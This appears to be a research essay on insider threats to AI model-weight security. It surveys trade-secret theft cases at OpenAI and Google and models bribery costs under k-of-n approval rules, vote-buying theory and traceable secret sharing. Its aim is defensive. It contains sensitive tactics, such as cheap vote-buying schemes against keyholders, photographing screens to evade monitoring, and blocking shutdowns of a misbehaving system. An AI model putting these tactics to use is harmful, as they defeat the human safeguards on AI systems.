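Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. It carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recorded at OpenAI throughout September, and many of these included discussions of "what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. The recorder found behind the television had been there only about two days, so most of those recordings must have come from another device or an earlier installation.

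Prosecutors also claim that the employee uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). If they can prove this, the case against him would involve much more than one hidden microphone. It would still be unclear whether he collected the material for a government, a future employer or himself.

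The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. On 24 November Tse, who had refused to release Alfozan in October, granted a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan was to put up $500,000 himself, with three friends guaranteeing the rest. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

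### Linwei Ding's start-up

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, then a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of the company's confidential material on AI to his personal cloud account, according to evidence from his jury trial summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company in Shanghai. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

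The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). That headline overstates the ruling, because the trade-secret convictions stand. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

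Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, and his pitches to investors cited China's national policy of promoting AI. An engineer can use a government's enthusiasm for AI to raise money without taking orders from it. The evidence at trial showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, in a phrase quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Ding still kept more than 2,000 pages for months.

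Ding's case is hard to use for estimating bribes because he had no obvious need for a buyer. He hoped to profit as a founder, and a founder's share of a successful AI company could be worth far more than any bribe in the known cases. An engineer with that option may refuse to sell secrets at a low price but still take them for their own company.

A company or government that wants an engineer's knowledge can also often hire the engineer instead of paying a bribe. The engineer may lawfully bring general skill and experience to the new job, but not the old employer's secrets. Recruiters therefore have less reason to pay bribes for what a good employee knows. Bribery remains useful for getting things that stay behind when the employee leaves, such as model weights, login credentials and the power to approve something.

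In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft: Ding's company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three bodies connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Such sanctions make it riskier to back someone who has stolen secrets, and may lead investors to ask harder questions about where a founder's technology came from. They are unlikely to deter an intelligence service that does not need American money.

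### Photographs before a flight to Iran

Prosecutors in California charged three more engineers in February 2026. Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali are sisters who worked at Google and later at another technology company. Mohammadjavad Khosravi, Samaneh's husband, worked at a third company. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the allegations, which concern processor security and cryptography rather than AI models.

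The sisters allegedly sent Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform, and the files later turned up on personal devices and on work devices at the other companies. Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then allegedly signed a false statement that she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside Google.

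According to the indictment, the couple switched to photographing their screens and took hundreds of pictures over several months. On the night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of her husband's work screen. Those pictures were opened on one of her personal devices while the couple was in Iran.

The charges are conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction, but not economic espionage. The announcement does not describe a payment or an instruction from anyone in Iran. The alleged secrets reached the country, but prosecutors have not said that its government received them.

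If the account is accurate, Google's monitoring worked against bulk file transfers, and the defendants adapted by using a phone camera. Good network monitoring at an AI company would probably have a similar effect, making weights very hard to remove but leaving a few dozen pages about a new chip or training method easy to photograph. In all three cases, the material was documents or conversations, and nobody has accused any of these engineers of copying a model.

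### The known prices on an AI engineer's salary

Scaling these prices by salary gives a crude estimate for people with keys to AI systems. Abouammo gained about sixteen months' pay for less than six months of help. Sixteen months of Alfozan's base salary, used here only as an example of what an AI engineer earns, is about $518,000. The $200 allegedly paid for each picture at Coinbase was about two weeks' pay, which would be about $15,000 at Alfozan's salary.

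The survey by Gaia and colleagues implies much higher prices. The median among students who named a price would be between $1.3 million and $12.8 million if it were scaled up from the imaginary nurse's aide's pay to a salary of $385,000.

These conversions use only base salary, but many AI employees receive a large part of their pay in stock, so the true equivalents could be several times higher. There is also no strong reason to expect bribes to rise in proportion to pay. Another $500,000 may matter much less to someone who already has several million dollars than to a colleague on the same salary with large debts.

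Even the low end of this range is far more than criminals usually pay. A thief who pays $1,000 for a SIM swap will not offer $1 million for an engineer's help unless he has a plan he is confident will make money. Kriuchkov's group promised the Tesla employee that much only because it expected a ransom. A government does not need to recover its money through a ransom.

### Why a keyholder could cost much more

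Few people can move a frontier model's weights, which makes it much harder for a buyer to find one who would accept a bribe. When the students imagined being a doctor, 3% said they would sell a patient's information for less than $10,000. If that rate applied to these people and their choices were independent, a buyer who approached 100 of them would have about a 95% chance that at least one would accept. With three candidates, the chance would be about 9%. The real rate is probably lower, because moving weights is far more serious than revealing one patient's details.

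It also takes fewer refusals to end the buyer's attempt. If a recruiter approaches one of three keyholders and is reported, the company learns what the buyer wants, and the recruiter has probably lost the chance to recruit the other two.

Stealing model weights is also more likely to be detected than misusing customer records, which raises the lowest bribe an employee would accept. A support agent opens customer records all day, so one improper look-up is easy to overlook. Sending a terabyte of weights to a home computer is easier to notice because nobody's normal work requires it.

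This argument is strong for copying weights and weaker for everything else. Researchers change training data and code constantly, and a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake. An engineer who deliberately delays shutting down a misbehaving system at three in the morning can appear to have been asleep. A keyholder paid to do either may be as hard to catch as Abouammo was, because neither involves a large data transfer that the company could notice.

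Some keyholders would also have a strong moral objection. If they believe a stolen model could help someone build a weapon, they may treat the request very differently from a request for a phone number. But a recruiter can present the same act more favorably, as helping a poorer country catch up or ending one company's control of a technology. Ideology and loyalty motivated many of the spies in Herbig's study who took no money, and there is no reason to think they couldn't also motivate engineers.

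### What a state can offer besides cash

A state can offer rewards that a table of prices leaves out, such as the job Alzabarah got in Saudi Arabia. Someone with keys to an AI system might be offered a laboratory to run, a large supply of computing power and a title. These would suit an ambitious researcher better than cash, and the researcher could explain them to friends and tax officials.

An employee who plans to stay at the company has to fear detection for years, but one who copies the weights and flies home the next day has to fear it only until take-off. If that employee has a job waiting at home, and their home country has no extradition treaty with the United States, the lowest bribe they would accept could fall close to whatever it takes to overcome their conscience.

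That makes the speed of detection as important as its likelihood. A company that reviews unusual transfers once a week would be too late to stop an insider who fled as quickly as Alzabarah did. If it blocked those transfers automatically, it would not need to catch the insider before they fled.

Governments can also use threats instead of bribes. If an engineer's parents live under an authoritarian government, its officials may threaten the family, and the engineer may cooperate to protect them. Paying the engineer more does almost nothing to help, but a confidential way to report the threat and practical help for the family might.

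A buyer who expects weights or a training method to save years of research can also afford to keep raising the offer. If keyholders are hard to bribe, criminals may therefore make fewer attempts and states may offer more.

### Cheaper people with the same access

A keyholder's high salary protects a company only if everyone with equivalent access is equally hard to bribe. Cloud administrators may be able to access the machines where a model runs, and data centre technicians can physically handle the drives. An outside firm may maintain the software that controls who can log in, and help desk staff may be able to reset a senior engineer's password. Some of these people earn a fraction of what the engineer does and have no stock in the AI company.

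João Roque allegedly sold his password for about $900, far less than the roughly $100 million thieves reached with it. An AI company would face the same problem if its help desk could reset a keyholder's login, because the relevant price would then be the bribe a support worker would accept.

Encryption can help, since a technician who removes a drive cannot read its contents without the key. A rule that no single reset gives access to weights can also help. The known prices are most useful to an AI company for finding weak points. Wherever a modestly paid worker could reach the weights alone, the company should assume that the access might sell for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars.

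Outside business ties also deserve attention. Ding concealed his roles at two Chinese companies from Google. CNBC described Alfozan as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm that lists a prince as another partner, although nobody has accused the prince of wrongdoing. Requiring employees to disclose such roles would give honest employees a way to resolve conflicts and make hidden conflicts easier to treat as a warning, though it would not stop a determined thief.

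### What security standards cover

The best-known study of model theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), written for the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways to attack an AI company, including bribing or persuading its staff. It also sets out five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The third is the lowest level meant to withstand insiders as well as organised cybercrime groups.

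RAND gave each kind of attacker a rough budget for a single operation: up to $1 million for a criminal syndicate, $10 million for a routine operation by a leading state, and as much as $1 billion for a state's top-priority operation. A bribe of $1.3 million to $12.8 million exceeds the syndicate's budget, may strain the routine state budget, and is a small fraction of the top-priority budget. These budgets are planning assumptions and cover much more than bribes, so they can't show what a keyholder would accept. They do suggest that price alone will not deter a determined government.

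RAND's recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing how many people can access the weights, both of which also make bribery harder.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for models that might help someone make weapons. Its published security standard at the time aimed to stop criminal groups and most employees from stealing model weights. It excluded insiders whom a state had compromised and "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request additional access. Those two groups include most of the people a government would want to bribe.

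Although the standard excluded such people, Anthropic said at the time that it required two people to authorise access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. A speed limit suits this threat well. If the permitted flow were a hundredth of the 100 megabits a second assumed earlier, copying a terabyte would take about three months instead of 22 hours, and the insider would have to keep the job and go unnoticed the whole time. The two-person rule means a buyer must also deal with a second keyholder, whose price would have to be estimated separately.

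The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework based its security recommendations on RAND's levels. It recommended roughly the second level for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The second level is below the one RAND designed to withstand insiders. Both companies' documents are well over a year old, and neither describes every control in use, which is sensible because publishing the details would help a recruiter choose a target.

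The US government has begun asking companies to do more. Under voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, the White House said on 3 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Those standards could cover bribery, for example by requiring companies to log every access to weights, include contractors in their checks and test whether one employee can bypass an approval. An auditor could also send staff a fake offer and count how many report it. This would give the company a record of refusals, which court cases almost never provide, though it couldn't show how someone would respond to real money. Auditors will need wide access to do this work, so a buyer may approach them too.

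## What it would cost to corrupt several keyholders

If two engineers must both approve any copying of a model's weights, bribing one of them isn't enough to get a copy. This is an example of a k-of-n threshold, in which n people hold keys and any k of them can approve an action. A 3-of-5 rule lets a company act while two keyholders are on holiday, but prevents one corrupt employee from acting alone.

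### Forcing an action and blocking one

When an action requires approval from k of n keyholders, a buyer must corrupt k of them to force it through. To block an action that everyone else wants, the buyer needs n − k + 1, which leaves the honest keyholders one approval short. Under a 3-of-5 rule, both numbers are three. Under a 4-of-5 rule, forcing an action through takes four corrupt keyholders and blocking one takes two.

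In a group of n keyholders, the number an attacker must corrupt to approve an action and the number they must corrupt to block it always add up to n + 1. Each extra approval required to protect against misuse therefore makes obstruction cheaper. If a company requires four of five keyholders to approve every action, stealing the weights takes four corrupt people, but two can prevent a shutdown. One may be enough if another keyholder is on a flight. Blocking may also cost less per person, because it is harder to detect.

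A company can avoid much of this problem by setting a separate threshold for each action. It might require approval from four of five keyholders to copy the weights but from only two to stop a system. A buyer would then have to corrupt four people to prevent a shutdown. Two corrupt keyholders could cause an outage, but the company can usually restart a system, whereas it can't recall stolen weights. If an outage would be dangerous, the company could add keyholders instead. Under a 4-of-7 rule, a buyer would need four people either to force an action or to block it.

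### Adding up the bribes

If each keyholder has a separate lowest acceptable bribe, the minimum cost of corrupting k of them is the sum of the k lowest bribes. Suppose five keyholders would accept $1 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $10 million. Forcing an action would cost $4.5 million under a 3-of-5 rule and $8.5 million under a 4-of-5 rule. Blocking an action under the 4-of-5 rule would cost $2.5 million, because only two keyholders would have to withhold approval. All three sums are below the $10 million that RAND assumed for a routine operation by a leading state.

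If the five keyholders would accept similar bribes, corrupting three of them costs only three times as much as corrupting one, and a government that can afford one bribe can often afford three.

However, some people may refuse any bribe. In Gaia and colleagues' survey, 65% of the students who imagined being a doctor refused any sum. If the same share of keyholders would refuse, and each decided independently, a briber with an unlimited budget would have about an 88% chance of corrupting at least one of five keyholders, but only about a 24% chance of corrupting at least three. The students faced no real offer, so 24% may be too low.

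The buyer doesn't know in advance how large a bribe each keyholder would accept. To find the three who would accept the least, the buyer has to talk to keyholders, any of whom may report the conversation.

### Approaching five people in turn

Suppose a buyer approaches five keyholders one at a time. Each has a 20% chance of accepting, a 30% chance of reporting the offer, and a 50% chance of refusing and telling nobody. A report ends the attempt. These probabilities are invented, and the chance of acceptance is twice Ellis Pinsky's estimate for phone company employees.

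If the buyer needs only one of the five keyholders, the chance of success starts with the 0.2 probability that the first accepts. The buyer reaches the second only if the first refuses silently, which has a probability of 0.5, so the second adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Each later keyholder adds half as much as the one before, for a total of 0.3875, or about 39%.

If the buyer needs three keyholders, the chance that the first three people approached all accept is 0.2³, or 0.008. The third acceptance could instead come from the fourth person, after one silent refusal. This can happen in three ways, which together add 0.012. It could also come from the fifth person, after two silent refusals. This can happen in six ways, which together add another 0.012. The total is 0.032, or about 3%.

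| Acceptances needed | Offers may be reported | Nobody reports | All five accept or refuse together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 26% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 20% |

Needing three keyholders to accept bribes instead of one triples the number of bribes and cuts the buyer's chance of success to about a twelfth. If four of five keyholders must approve an action, the buyer has a 0.5% chance of forcing one through and a 13% chance of blocking one.

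Reporting roughly halves the buyer's chance of getting three acceptances and makes the attempt dangerous. A buyer who needs three keyholders and gives up after three silent refusals would be reported about 74% of the time. By then, one or two people may already have taken money and would have to worry about what the buyer might tell the police.

The last column of the table assumes a 20% chance that all five keyholders accept the offer and an 80% chance that they all refuse. The buyer's chance of success is then 20% no matter how many approvals the company requires.

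Real groups will be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that something makes all five respond alike, and otherwise they decide independently. With reporting, the chance of three acceptances rises from 3% to about 7%. Raising the requirement from three to five would reduce it only to about 5%, because extra keys don't help when everyone responds alike. Making the five independent would reduce it to 3% while still requiring only three keys. Once a company requires several approvals, it may gain more by choosing independent keyholders than by requiring more keys.

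Independence among keyholders helps the buyer when corrupting one is enough. A buyer who needs any one of five has a 39% chance of success if they respond independently, because each one is a separate opportunity, and a 20% chance if they respond alike. This is another reason to avoid a 5-of-5 rule for shutdowns, since corrupting any one keyholder would let the buyer block a shutdown.

### Why keyholders might say yes together

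One bribed keyholder can recruit the others, as prosecutors described in the AT&T case and plaintiffs allege in the TaskUs case. Layoffs or a bitter dispute with their employer may also make all five keyholders easier to recruit in the same week, if it angers them all at once.

A shared manager is a more direct problem, because if three keyholders routinely approve whatever their manager asks for, a buyer needs to bribe only the manager. The keyholders may be honest and never learn of the bribe. A company could therefore count approvals from people who report to the same manager as one approval. It should do the same for keyholders whose logins a single administrator can reset.

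Keyholders from one country may all have relatives whom the same government can threaten. Courts or security services might also compel several keyholders at once, without paying them. A company could place keys with offices or outside organisations in different countries, rather than sort employees by nationality, so that no one government can compel enough keyholders to reach the threshold.

Keyholders can share a financial motive even if nobody offers them anything. If all five own stock that would fall sharply after a shutdown, they have the same reason to delay one. A keyholder without company stock, such as one at an outside auditor, would not have that reason. However, outsiders may understand the system less well and respond more slowly, and an auditor that depends on the company for most of its income is not very independent.

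### Paying people whose votes don't matter

A buyer may be able to pay less than the sum of the keyholders' separate prices by playing them off against one another. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how an outsider can control a committee's decision at no cost by rewarding decisive votes differently from other votes.

The working-paper version, Dal Bó (2004), explains this with three neighbours who own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it for very little and build on it. The sale would leave each neighbour, say, $10,000 worse off, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

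If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour can't change the result and might as well vote yes and take the penny. If the other two split, the neighbour's yes decides the matter, but the developer's $10,000 covers the loss. Each neighbour is therefore better off voting yes whatever the others do. When all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer gets the land for three pennies.

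Under a 3-of-5 rule, a buyer would need at least four people to accept such an offer, so that each could expect the action to go ahead without their approval. The tactic fails when the decision must be unanimous, because every approval is then decisive and the buyer has to compensate everyone in full. It also fails under a 4-of-5 rule if one keyholder is incorruptible, because the buyer then needs all four of the others.

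Dal Bó assumes that there is only one buyer, who can see how everyone voted and whose promises the members believe. The members can talk to each other but can't make binding agreements. They care about the result and the money, but not about how they themselves vote.

The last assumption fits keyholders badly, because someone who approves an illegal copy of the weights risks dismissal and prison whether or not the approval was decisive. Dal Bó also analyses this case. Let V be the harm a member suffers from voting yes, and D the harm a member suffers if the proposal passes. With three members and two votes needed, the cheapest bribes total 3V or 2(V + D), whichever is less. Bribing all three members lets the buyer avoid paying for D, since no single vote is then decisive, but the buyer has to pay for V either way.

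By the same reasoning, a buyer facing a 3-of-5 rule can pay three people V + D each or four people V each. If V is $1 million and D is $500,000, paying three people costs $4.5 million and paying four costs $4 million. If D is only $200,000, paying three is cheaper, at $3.6 million. Most of a keyholder's price probably comes from the risk of getting caught and the wrongness of the act, so paying an extra person would save the buyer little.

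The developer's offer also works only if each neighbour trusts the developer to pay $10,000 it expects never to owe. Criminal buyers have trouble making even simple promises credible, and Kriuchkov's group had this problem with the Tesla employee.

### Cheap groups with simpler bribes

Buyers may be able to exploit the same weakness without tying payments to other people's votes. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a buyer who pays each member only for their own vote. In the model, only the member knows how much they dislike the proposal, and that dislike is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

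Suppose the buyer needs two votes out of three and wants to be certain of winning. Paying only two members costs 2, because each might have the strongest possible dislike, which is 1. Paying all three costs only about 0.89. If the others vote yes whenever their dislike is below some cutoff v, a member's vote is decisive with probability 2v(1 − v). A member whose dislike equals the cutoff therefore compares the bribe with an expected loss of v × 2v(1 − v). That loss never exceeds 8/27, or about 0.30, so paying each of the three slightly more than that is enough.

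Their formula gives these costs for five keyholders, measured in units of the strongest possible dislike:

| Rule | Bribe only as many as needed | Bribe all five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 1.64 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 5 |

Requiring approval from 3 of 5 keyholders instead of 2 of 3 therefore raises the minimum total cost of corrupting enough of them by only about 17%. Requiring everyone's approval makes the group far more expensive to corrupt but lets any one keyholder block the action.

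In this model the buyer announces the bribes publicly, so each member knows the others have received the same offer. Someone recruiting keyholders in secret could hardly do that. The model also leaves out what a member personally stands to lose by voting yes. And to make everyone feel dispensable, a buyer has to approach more people than the threshold requires, each of whom may report the offer. In the example of five approaches, the chance that all five would accept was 0.03%.

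Chen and Zápal (2019) analyse a leader who buys members' votes one at a time and can pay up front. The leader has to compensate the first members fully because their votes are indispensable, but can offer later members close to nothing because their votes are dispensable. This suggests that the bribe a keyholder would accept can depend on when they are approached, as well as on their salary or conscience. A company can limit this effect by keeping keyholders from learning who else has approved a request.

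### Whether secret approval helps

If a buyer can't see who approved an action, they can tie payments only to whether it goes through. In Dal Bó's example of three neighbours, the developer would then have to promise two of them full compensation, about $20,000 in total instead of three pennies.

But a buyer who offers each person a fixed sum for a yes vote also has to spend about $20,000. Secrecy therefore removes the nearly free option, but corrupting the group still costs no more than ordinary bribery. This fits the finding in *On the buyability of voting bodies* (Morgan and Várdy, 2011) that a secret ballot works well against competing buyers but much less well against a single one.

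Individual votes are also hard to keep secret in a group of five. *Vote Buying* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2023) notes that political operatives can infer how individuals voted when the voting unit is small enough. If all five keyholders must approve, the buyer can tell from the result alone that each one did. Under any approval rule, a keyholder can also film the screen while approving to show the buyer.

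Hiding approvals from the company as well would be a mistake, because it would make corrupt keyholders harder to catch. Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless members face strong, well-informed pressure to vote correctly. A company could give its investigators a log of approvals and hide it from everyone else, including the other keyholders. A buyer would then have reason to bribe the log's custodian. Dal Bó notes that if a buyer has a spy who can see secret votes, public voting is better, because the people who should hold members to account can also see the votes.

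Dal Bó also considers letting members change the rule before they vote. If any member can demand unanimity, the buyer has to compensate everyone in full. An AI company could let any keyholder demand all five approvals before anyone copies the weights. An honest keyholder who suspected something could then stop the copy without proving bribery. The same right would be dangerous for shutdowns, because one bribed keyholder could keep a system running.

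### When someone else can win the votes back

A buyer may face an opponent who tries to undo the bribes. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies two buyers who take turns making offers to legislators, with the losing side always getting a last chance to respond. It shows that the first buyer often does better by paying more legislators than a majority requires.

Suppose three of five votes are enough, the members have no preference of their own, and the opponent will spend up to $6 million. If the first buyer pays only three members, the opponent has to win back just one, so each must receive $6 million, or $18 million in total. If the buyer pays four, the opponent has to win back two, so each needs only $3 million and the total falls to $12 million. Paying all five takes $2 million each, or $10 million in total.

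If the members dislike the proposal and each wants another $3 million to support it, the totals become $27 million for three members, $24 million for four and $25 million for five, which makes four the cheapest number.

In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (2000), Banks found an error in the original paper's condition for when a bare majority is the cheapest choice. Groseclose and Snyder accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and repaired the result with an extra assumption. The example above doesn't depend on that condition.

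In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019), volunteers played the two buyers, and the experimenters fixed the seven legislators' responses in advance. The volunteers bought supermajorities, and when the stakes or the legislators' preferences changed, their behaviour changed in most of the ways the theory predicted. The exact predictions for the number and size of bribes were not very accurate. The theory also worked less well when both buyers moved at once, which matters because critics consider its fixed order of moves artificial.

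Two rival buyers could plausibly compete over whether an AI company releases a model. When someone is secretly stealing weights, their most likely opponent is the company itself. The company could act last by waiting a day or two between the keyholders' approval and the copying. During that time, it could check the request with each keyholder separately and let any of them withdraw approval.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a buyer who has bribed four keyholders can lose one and still have enough approvals. But if one of the four tells the company about the bribe, the company can cancel the copy no matter how many approvals remain. Each extra bribe therefore protects the buyer against withdrawals but makes a confession more likely, particularly if the company rewards people who come forward.

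### Tracing a key share that someone has sold

A company can use secret sharing to divide a cryptographic key among keyholders instead of asking them for approvals. Any k shares rebuild the key, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The company could then encrypt the weights so that a copy of the file is useless without the key.

A keyholder with direct access to a share can copy and sell it without leaving any trace, whereas approving a request leaves a log entry. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical advertiser who offers $100 for each share and promises that nobody will be able to prove who sold one. A holder may reason that selling alone is harmless, because one share reveals nothing. If many others are selling, refusing forfeits the $100 without protecting the secret. Dal Bó's neighbours are in much the same position.

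Traceable secret sharing is designed to remove that immunity. If investigators obtain what the sellers supplied and the program that combines it, a tracing procedure can identify at least one seller and produce evidence that a third party can check. The person who issued the shares can't fabricate such evidence against an honest holder, even with the help of every other holder.

The 2021 construction needed very large shares and a complicated tracing procedure. Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, gave more practical versions, one of which is based on the widely used Shamir scheme. In that scheme, the secret is the value of a curve at zero and each share is a point on the curve. Boneh and colleagues place each holder's point at a random position. If corrupt holders build a program containing their shares, investigators can run it on carefully chosen extra points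 and, without reading its code, use the outputs to work out the positions of the shares inside, which identify the sellers. Each share is only about twice as long as the secret.

Tracing can help only when there are fewer sellers than the threshold. If enough holders work together to meet the threshold, they can rebuild the secret and sell that instead of their shares, and it contains nothing to identify them. Under a 3-of-5 rule, tracing can help against one or two sellers but not three. It may still deter the first seller, who can't be sure that two more will follow.

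A related method applies when enough corrupt keyholders collude to reach the threshold. In threshold decryption, holders use their shares to decrypt data together without rebuilding the key. Boneh, Partap and Rotem show how to trace a decryption program to at least one member of the group that built it in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*. The corrupt holders could avoid this by keeping the program and decrypting files for the buyer on request. With model weights, they can more easily decrypt the weights once and hand over the result, which contains no information about whose shares they used.

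*Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* (Bormet, Faust and Othman, 2026) reports that existing methods for threshold decryption are vulnerable when the buyer is another member of the group. This matters because a bribed keyholder may be the best person to recruit the next one. The paper proposes methods that identify several sellers instead of one. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that sellers of ordinary secret shares could easily build programs that defeated the guarantees of all earlier schemes, and offered schemes with stronger guarantees. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proved that tracing is impossible in its setting if the seller's program can remember earlier queries.

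*Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) also extends tracing beyond k-of-n rules. A company could therefore combine tracing with a rule that requires, for instance, two of its own employees and one outside auditor. The keyholders would then be more independent of one another than under a rule that accepts any three people.

All these methods work only if investigators obtain what the sellers supplied. A criminal may expose it by advertising it for resale, but an intelligence service that wants the weights for itself has no reason to do so. A seller who expects the buyer to keep the share private may therefore see little risk in the sale. A company can rely less on tracing by keeping each share inside a hardware device that can use it without revealing it. A bribed keyholder would then have to approve a request on the company's system, which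 could enforce a waiting period and give the other keyholders a chance to object.
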